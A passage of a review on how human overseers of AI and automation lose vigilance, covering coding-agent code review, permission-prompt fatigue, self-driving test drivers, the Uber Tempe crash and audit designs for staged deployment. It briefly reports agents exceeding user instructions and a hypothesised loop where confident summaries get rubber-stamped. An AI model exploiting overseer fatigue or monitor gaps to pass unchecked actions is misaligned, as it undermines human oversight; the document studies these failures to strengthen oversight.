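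Participants in that experiment did not learn whether their answers were right, so they had little chance of noticing a change. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) describes an experiment in which another 80 people saw the correct answer after every image. Trust still did not follow the aid's reliability, but people who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout. By the end, their aid was right only half the time, yet they trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that had become perfect. This looks like a strong primacy effect, but the statistical test seems to treat each person's six blocks of images as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result.

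### Judging too soon

People can also report changes that have not happened. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a virtual robot arm sort objects into two bins. The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of objects correctly. Once a student felt sure of the robot's reliability, that reliability either stayed the same or changed by 25 or 50 percentage points. The student then watched until they felt sure again, and said whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

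Students typically decided after watching five to seven more objects. They were right 67% of the time about 50-point changes and 48% of the time about 25-point changes. When nothing had changed, they were right 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three answers. Students who watched for longer tended to be more accurate. The time they took to notice rises and falls did not differ significantly, so the slow recovery of Hutchinson's students probably does not mean that improvements are harder to see.

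Furuya and colleagues compare the students with someone who simply counts successes. If the robot improves from 50% to 75%, it has an 83% chance of sorting at least four of the next six objects correctly, but students recognised this change only half the time. The comparison overstates how well counting works. A robot that is still at 50% also sorts at least four of six correctly 34% of the time, so even a perfect counter would make many mistakes with so few observations.

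In both this experiment and the phone-screen experiment, reliability changed in about two thirds of the scenarios, and participants knew to look for a change. An overseer at work may see one real decline a year, so they should demand much more evidence before reporting one. They will then detect real declines more slowly than people in these experiments, even if they are equally able to tell them from chance variation.

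Overseers also have to find errors before they can count them. If a reviewer catches only half of all errors, a rise from 1% to 2% looks like a rise from 0.5% to 1%, and the reviewer needs about 2,000 outputs to detect it instead of 1,000. The problem is worse if the reviewer checks less carefully as the system declines. A reviewer who used to catch every error and now catches half will find about one error per 100 outputs both before and after the error rate doubles, and so will see no change.

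## People reviewing the work of coding agents

Software developers find many errors by running tests, small programs that compare the code's output with the right answer. A failed test is hard to overlook, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so code can pass them all and still be wrong. A developer who oversees a coding agent will therefore face both visible failures and errors that no test catches.

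In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, a self-contained piece of code. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The function had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could move on, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

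The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained a silent error that passed the checks, and in the remaining two it failed the checks and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round. The order varied between participants but was the same in both rounds for each participant. Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions.

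One task was to add up a member's bill from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who paid $40 and got $40 back would have a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the problem, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, since ignoring those is correct. To find the error, a participant had to think of testing a refund or read the code closely enough to see how it handled refunds.

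Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 65 cases they went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of these they only did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the error. Five times they had this evidence but did not understand what it meant, much like Manzey's students who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

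### Errors that follow a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that the effect may fade after a single success. The two-speed delta rule is consistent with an effect this brief. In Manzey's experiment, by contrast, students who had seen one early failure still checked more thoroughly two hours later.

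The result is fragile. The 11 cases came from only six people. Even if each case were independent, 1 of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 41%, and 12 of 24 with a rate from 29% to 71%. In a test that allowed for repeated observations of the same people, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046).

The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the billing errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about merging timetable slots, so a few hard tasks could give the smaller group a low rate. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average (p = 0.020), but each average comes from only 11 or 12 people.

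The overall comparison also shows no sign of an effect. Participants fixed 39% of silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. If a failure raised vigilance and the effect then wore off, the six people who had a success between the failure and the silent error should have fixed about 39%. They fixed 9%, which a fading effect cannot explain. They may have been tired, since they always met the silent error last in the round, or they may have been weaker programmers or unlucky.

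The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups' successes, 12 and 1, add up to 13 of 35 (37%), but the reported 40% would require 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate becomes 2 of 11, and a standard exact test that ignores repeated observations gives a p-value of about 0.14.

But the overall comparison is weak evidence that visible failures have no effect. Everyone saw a visible failure in the first round, so half of the errors counted as "before" a failure came after that one. A convincing test would need many more people and the same silent errors in every position.

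### Learning about missed errors

Participants improved much more between rounds. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but when they had produced evidence of an error, they recognised it more often (19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first).

Seeing their results may have caused this. One participant felt good about all three solutions but, after learning that one was wrong, suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice is an equally plausible explanation, because by the second round participants knew the program and the style of the tasks. Everyone saw their results, so no comparison group had only the practice. The results also revealed that the experiment contained hidden errors, which a developer at work would not conclude from one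 bad result.

If the feedback did help, when an overseer learns of an error may matter as well as when the system makes it. An error made on Monday but discovered on Friday doesn't affect the overseer's checking until Friday. By revealing such errors, feedback could also interrupt learned carelessness.

Participants were poor judges of whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, after they saw their results.

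Kaufman and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same problem with assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true of a program's result. Each of 86 participants judged ten assertions written by language models. They recognised 73.9% of the correct ones but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing at random. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

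The time people spent was more informative. Kaufman and colleagues report that participants took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. In Dissanayake's experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

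Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better than asking how confident they were. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with their own usual standard, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

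### Approving one command after another

Reviewing a function takes minutes, while a developer can answer a permission prompt in a second. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

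This experiment is the closest to the example of the developer with 300 prompts, and it suggests that people become less vigilant over a long run of harmless commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting one early would have helped them catch another later. It also does not separate the effect of the number of harmless commands from the effect of time on task. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

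The testers' low vigilance at the start matters more than its later decline. Even early in a session, five out of six testers approved a dangerous command. They had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its product. The programmer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about security against attacks, but he agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" (Willison, 2026).

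People are much better at catching dangerous commands when these are common and they know to look for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. The contrast with Anthropic's testers fits the prevalence effect, but a game differs from paid work in too many ways to establish that prevalence caused the difference. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end as time ran out.

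In real use, approval has become more common. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published earlier in 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the share was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic's August figures also show that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

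Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, rather than from growing trust.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people who planned work with a group of AI agents often checked intermediate results early in the session but did so less in the second half, as they hurried to finish. Their trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The threshold rule for checking predicts this combination of less checking and more trust, which the researchers call a paradox. The increase in trust is hard to interpret, because the earlier rating was of language models in general and the later one was of this system.

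### What experienced users do

A user who stops approving each command may still be overseeing the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the company's coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns (the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

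Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand, which leaves new users with little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, as experienced users do. But complacency could produce the same figures. A user tired of prompts could turn them off, pay little attention, and interrupt only when the agent gets stuck or does something obviously wrong.

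The increase in interruptions does not show that experienced users are more watchful. Suppose that all users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they do not. If a fifth of turns run without approval, the overall interruption rate is 5%, and if two fifths do, it is 9%. These rates match Anthropic's figures, although the users in the example are no better at noticing errors and only raise more of their objections during the work instead of at the approval prompt.

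The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the shares are approximate.

Other details support the more favourable reading. The agent asks for approval by default, so some new users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken time to change the setting. Users can also reasonably step in less often if the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

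Interviews provide little evidence that experienced users watch coding agents closely as they work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. They gave it small tasks and reviewed the finished code, which is sensible if the review is good. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that these developers tended to assume code was correct if it passed its tests, which would let silent errors through. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, so practice may differ elsewhere or have changed since.

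To tell complacency from a change of method, researchers would need to know what went wrong in the turns that users did not interrupt. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 20 of 1,000 turns, and a user interrupts 90 turns. Interrupting at random would stop about two of the 20 harmful actions, so a user who stops 15 is paying attention. Anthropic's records show how often users interrupt, but not how many turns were harmful or how many of the harmful ones users stopped.

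It would also help to know whether the same users go back to approving each step when the agent works on something dangerous, such as a live customer database, and how many harmful changes their final review misses. Users who have changed methods sensibly should be more careful when the stakes are higher, so leaving the approval prompts off in those cases would suggest complacency.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for several warning signs, including shorter reviews, less disagreement with the agent, and reviewers who do not ask for more information as the stakes rise. Reviews can also become shorter and disagreement less frequent when an agent improves, so these two signs are reasons to investigate but not proof that reviewers have become less vigilant. Testing reviewers with planted errors could determine whether they have.

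### Rising approval of finished code

The same ambiguity arises when people review finished code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that someone usually reviews before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

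Reviewers became more lenient toward agents' pull requests but not toward those written by humans. In January 2025, people working on the same projects approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of humans'. By June, the rates were about 39% for agents and 29% for humans. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so a shift to smaller changes does not explain the trend.

Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were becoming habituated. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. This is weak evidence, because reviewers write comments largely to ask for changes, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if people read it just as closely. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and the agents received updates in that period.

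*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second analysis of the same reviewers, confirmed that approval rose gradually but found no decline in how varied, specific or constructive the comments were. This further weakens the case for habituation but does not rule it out, since a reviewer who only glances at most pull requests can still write good comments on a few. If reviewers were habituating, a manager who looked only at the quality of comments would not notice.

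The growing volume of code may explain some of the loss of attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests without signs of AI use, so much of the decline was not specific to AI-written code. Over about the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. The same number of comments spread over three times as much code would mean about a third as many comments per line. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but examining each line much less.

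### Whether people can review every step

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agent products themselves weaken oversight, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while trying to get their own work done, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. Users who hand over the work also lose practice in the skills they need to judge it.

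People's approvals may also create a feedback loop, because companies can use them to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve any plan with a short, confident summary, training may favour such summaries, which make the next plan easier to approve without thought. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this possibility but do not measure it. Their evidence that skills decline comes mostly from other uses of AI and automation, so it remains uncertain how quickly the skills of people who supervise agents decline.

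One objection to reviewing every step more closely is that it takes too much time. A developer who spent two minutes on each of 300 prompts a week would need ten hours for the prompts alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the aim of human involvement as better results with less effort for the user overall, and reviewing everything would defeat that purpose. Anthropic likewise holds that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action.

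This reply is correct, but Mitchell and colleagues propose limits on what an agent may do without permission, not approval of every step. They want related actions grouped so that a person can review them together, and they recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. The disagreement is about whether a person who is free to intervene will notice when to do so. Dissanayake's participants were free to reject any of the agent's code, and they missed most of the silent errors.

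People who get fewer prompts do not necessarily answer them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately. Others first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions.

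Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, so automatic permission was not the main reason. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Yan cautions that the groups differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not be the cause. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause much fatigue. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people who see fewer routine prompts will examine the remaining ones more carefully.

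An automated check can take over some of the reviewing. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused only six. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check did less well on real cases in an earlier evaluation, where Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic warns against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

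If such a check stops most dangerous commands before they run, the developer sees fewer of their consequences and goes longer without seeing an error. The remaining errors are rarer and, judging by the testers' results, no easier for a person to spot. Developers could then become less vigilant about plans and finished code as well, but none of these studies followed people for long enough after the change to find out.

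## Field evidence and staged deployment

Most participants in the experiments so far spent a few hours with a system and had little to lose if it failed. Many drivers, by contrast, already supervise automation that is right nearly all the time but can kill someone when it is wrong. The best-controlled driving studies still take place on test tracks and in simulators. Evidence from public roads and workplaces is more realistic but harder to interpret.

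### A first failure after half an hour

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether drivers would step in when a car that had driven itself well for 30 minutes met an obstacle it could not handle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of 76 of the drivers, describes the set-up. Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a Swedish test track and followed another car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

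Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene, and had given examples such as objects in the lane. Sixty had also received classroom training. Reminders during the drive kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not.

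Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They were looking at the object, but most realised too late, or not at all, that they had to act themselves. Manzey's students failed differently, by opening the right readings without taking them in. A record of the drivers' gaze and hand position would have made them seem like careful supervisors. An invoice reviewer might fail in the same way as the drivers by noticing an odd payment and assuming that the system had handled it correctly.

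Every driver met the obstacle after 30 minutes, so the study cannot show that the reliable half hour caused the crashes. Some drivers might also have crashed after two minutes because they misunderstood what the car could do. Pipkorn and colleagues add that only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but drivers rated their trust afterwards, and anyone who had just waited for the car to brake had an obvious reason to rate it high. Drivers' behaviour before the obstacle appeared is better evidence. About 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead in that half hour, although they may have been inattentive from the start.

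Drivers on public roads may also come to leave emergencies to the car. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard after a couple of hours of driving. But they may have been right not to intervene, since the car was already avoiding the hazard.

### Early and late failures in driving simulators

Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, varied when the failure happened. In a driving simulator, 61 people took a 35-minute motorway trip in a self-driving car and were free to play games or browse the internet on a tablet. At one point the lane markings disappeared for 350 metres and the car zigzagged, drifting up to 1.2 metres sideways. About half the drivers experienced this one minute into the trip, and the others near the end, after the car had handled roadworks,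 a slow truck and a deer well.

After the early failure, drivers' trust recovered somewhat by the next rating, six minutes later, and then stopped rising, while trust in the car among the late-failure group grew until the car zigzagged. Among drivers who received accurate warnings from the car, those in the late-failure group rated their trust 7.65 points higher on average, on a 0-to-100 scale. The effect of timing is smaller than this difference, because the late-failure group gave most of its ratings before seeing any failure. The researchers did not find this difference among drivers whose warnings were sometimes wrong.

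A questionnaire after the drive provides a fairer comparison. Both groups started with average trust just under 60. Calculated from the published figures, average trust after the drive was about 70 for drivers who saw the early failure and 79 for those who saw the late one, even though the late failure was much fresher in memory. This looks like a lasting primacy effect, similar to the one among Nourani's trained participants, but Manchon and colleagues do not report a statistical test of the difference.

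Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found no effect of timing. Their 40 participants each took three simulated drives of about 15 minutes. In the third, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either near the start or near the end. Trust fell by an average of 31% after early failures and 35% after late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The early-failure group's trust recovered fully over the rest of the drive.

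The two studies may have produced different results because their "early" failures came at different points. Manchon's drivers saw the car fail almost as soon as they started using it. Ebinger's had already spent about half an hour with automated driving, although the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system. Manchon and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a malfunction midway through a drive sharply reduced trust, which then returned to its earlier level within minutes. They suggest that a failure does lasting harm to trust mainly when people have not yet seen the system work well. If so, an error on an overseer's first morning could have a larger effect than one on the second day, but errors in the second and tenth weeks might have much the same effect.

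These results concern trust, and there is less evidence about vigilance. Manchon and colleagues predicted that drivers would look at the road more after an early failure, but their published gaze comparisons do not separate the early-failure and late-failure groups. Ebinger and colleagues tracked how the early-failure group's attention changed. These drivers looked at the road more when the car swerved, then went back to their videos as soon as it drove properly again. By the end of the drive, they watched the road about as much as at the beginning.

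Trust took longer to recover than monitoring among Ebinger's drivers, while monitoring took longer in Manzey's experiment. Perhaps the results differ because Ebinger's drivers had no alarm to tell them when to look up from a video, but the driving result comes from only 19 people.

Drivers did watch more closely when they could see danger. In a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and a threatened loss of pay, Ebinger's participants spent 27% of the time looking at the tablet or other distractions, compared with 42% in sunny weather. The risky drive always came second, so the order may have affected the result. Still, the result suggests that people can adjust to a harder task if it looks harder, though a difficult invoice may look just like an easy one.

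### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

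The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. It had also designed that system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator in such cases. According to the NTSB, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down at it about six seconds before the crash. The operator looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

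The operator had completed the route 73 times with the automation driving. On the crash trip they looked down for nearly a third of the time, including 26.5 seconds straight on the previous lap, on the same section of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience as factors.

Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet, gave both jobs to one person, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard, because a second person could have spotted the hazard and their presence would have reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator also had more to do, and had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

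A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could have discovered the phone use. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

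The supervisors were overseers too, and they seem to have fallen into a version of the learned carelessness loop. Nobody had reported this operator, so nobody checked the recordings, which kept the operator's record clean. A supervisor who watched ten minutes of randomly chosen video from each operator every week would have had a good chance of noticing someone who looked down for a third of a trip.

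The NTSB describes the operator's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but a single crash cannot establish it, because nobody knows how the operator would have behaved in an ordinary car. A Tesla owner interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023) described answering emails on familiar roads with the automation on, but also recalled reading an entire newspaper on a phone while driving an ordinary Honda. Some drivers whose inattention is attributed to automation may be inattentive without it too.

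The crash also cannot show whether an earlier failure would have helped. The 73 completed runs may have included errors, since the system was still under development and operators routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Investigators study the trips that end in a crash, not the many on which an attentive operator prevented one or a distracted operator was lucky, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how often operators stop watching.

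The Uber crash is a single case, but it shows that training, clear rules and mortal danger do not guarantee that an overseer will watch. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, practised with dummy pedestrians on a closed course and knew they could lose their jobs for using a phone. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, limited the speed to 25 mph and installed cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the changes to supervision began to address the problem, but it did not measure whether operators became better at noticing failures.

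### After failures and AI assistance at work

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, studied a temporary algorithm failure in a field experiment in the logistics industry. After the failure, workers relied less on the algorithm's recommendations, and the joint performance of workers and algorithm got worse. Neither recovered completely once the algorithm was working normally again. The effect lasted longer than in most of the laboratory experiments, perhaps because a failure at work has real consequences or because the workers were exposed to it for longer.

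One benefit of the failure was that workers who had relied heavily on the algorithm put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. This is rare evidence from a real workplace that a failure can make people more careful, and it suggests that the effect depends on the person. Someone who already checks most recommendations is not very complacent, so a failure may only make them distrust the algorithm more. The experiment did not compare early failures with late ones, and its failure was a visible breakdown, which is easier to react to than a silent error.

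Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, without AI after becoming used to its help. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced an AI system that helps to find adenomas.

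The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% before AI arrived to 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. That would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

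The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may be partly responsible. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the detection rate is not enough to show how. Doctors may have lost some of their skill at recognising growths, or they may have kept the skill but searched less thoroughly because they had come to expect the AI to point things out. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the reason.

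Doctors who have lost skill need practice without AI, while those who are searching less need a reason to search. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the same doctors recorded examinations and pointing to the area where a growth might be. Doctors who were only searching less should recognise the growth as well as before. Manzey's students could still diagnose faults after working with an aid, but they had used it for only hours, whereas the Polish doctors had used AI routinely.

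The colonoscopy study is relevant because many plans for human oversight assume that a person can take over when the AI is unavailable or wrong. An organisation that tests its reviewers only once, before introducing a system, may greatly overestimate what they would catch a year later. The study did not vary when the AI made errors, so it is not evidence about the effect of their order.

### Why starting with easy cases can mislead

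In a staged deployment, an organisation gives a system more freedom step by step as its record grows. Suppose a company introduces the invoice system from the earlier example. At first the system handles only typed invoices from regular suppliers, and a reviewer approves every payment. After 300 invoices with no known errors, the company adds handwritten and foreign invoices. Later it lets the system pay small amounts without review. People also do this informally. For example, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer actions by hand after hundreds of sessions.

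Starting with easy cases limits the damage from errors while nobody knows how well the system works, and it lets reviewers learn the job before it becomes difficult. But this order also gives reviewers an error-free run just before the harder cases arrive. If vigilance falls during such runs, reviewers will be least watchful when the error rate jumps.

The good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a system got 1% of its outputs wrong, the chance that 300 in a row would be correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. So 300 outputs without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that reviewers catch all of them. If they catch a share *c* of errors, the highest plausible error rate *p* after *n* outputs with no error found is the solution to

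(1 − *cp*)^*n* = 0.05.

When errors are rare, this amounts to dividing the original bound by the catch rate. Dissanayake's participants fixed about 40% of silent errors. A reviewer with a 40% catch rate can therefore show only that the error rate is below 2.5%.

| Share of errors reviewers catch | Upper bound after 300 outputs with no error found | Outputs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
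| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 375 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 750 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,500 |

If the company then processes 10,000 invoices without review, a bound of 1% allows for up to 100 wrong payments, while a bound of 2.5% allows for up to 250. The company also has to estimate the catch rate. A reviewer who finds 8 of 20 known errors has a measured rate of 40%, but their true rate could plausibly be as low as 19%, which would raise the bound to 5.2%.

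All these bounds apply only to cases like the ones the system has already handled. Suppose the system gets 0.2% of typed invoices wrong and 8% of harder ones, and the harder ones will eventually make up a tenth of the work. Its overall error rate will then be about 1%. But if the first 300 invoices are all typed, there is a 55% chance that even reviewers who miss nothing will find no errors. If 30 of those 300 were harder invoices, the chance would be only 5%.

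Victor's test-track experiment suggests that reviewers may also lose track of what the system does alone and what it leaves to them, because each new stage changes this. A reviewer who knows the system converts currencies may assume it also checks the exchange rate. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make sure the driver unmistakably understands the need to stay in control. A company could do the equivalent for reviewers by listing, at every stage, the errors that only they can stop.

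### Four ways to protect reviewers' vigilance

A company could add several safeguards to a staged deployment. To compare how much staff time they take, suppose the company processes 2,000 invoices a month. An ordinary check takes 2 minutes, so checking them all would take about 67 hours a month. A full audit, in which someone works out the payment from the original invoice without seeing the system's answer, takes 10 minutes.

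| Safeguard | Example | Staff time | What experiments have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases early | 30 hard invoices, fully audited, among the first 300 | 5 hours, once | One early failure can lead to more checking for a few hours | The effect lasts into later stages |
| Random full audits | 5% of all invoices | 17 hours a month | Nothing directly, though the error estimate follows from random sampling | Audits make reviewers more careful |
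| Renewed scrutiny after updates | Ordinary checks of the next 300 invoices | 10 hours per update | Nothing directly | Reviewers take each new round seriously |
| Catch rate as a condition for the next stage | 40 invoices with known errors, at 10 minutes each to prepare and 2 to review | 8 hours per reviewer and stage | Researchers can measure what people catch | The condition makes later stages safer |

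None of the studies discussed so far tested any of these safeguards in a real staged deployment.

If the company includes 30 hard invoices in the first 300, a reviewer who catches every error has a 92% chance of seeing the system get at least one of the hard ones wrong, compared with 62% for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors. The full audits would reveal the errors reviewers missed, and the company could then show them to the reviewers.

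The main drawback is lost trust, which might lead reviewers to reject many correct payments or stop using the system. *When Algorithms Err* found that an early error led to a lasting drop in reliance, and the logistics workers performed worse after their algorithm failed. Mixing the hard invoices with easy ones should help, since people seem more forgiving of a system they have seen work well. The company should also hold these payments until the audits are complete, so the early errors do no harm. Reviewers who have seen the system misread handwriting may still overlook a wrong currency, since the training experiments found that people became careful mainly about the kind of failure they had experienced.

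Random full audits at a fixed rate prevent learned carelessness from affecting the evidence, because the number of audits does not fall as confidence rises. At Uber in Tempe, by contrast, supervisors looked mainly when they already suspected something. Auditors also cannot simply agree with the system's answer, because they do not see it.

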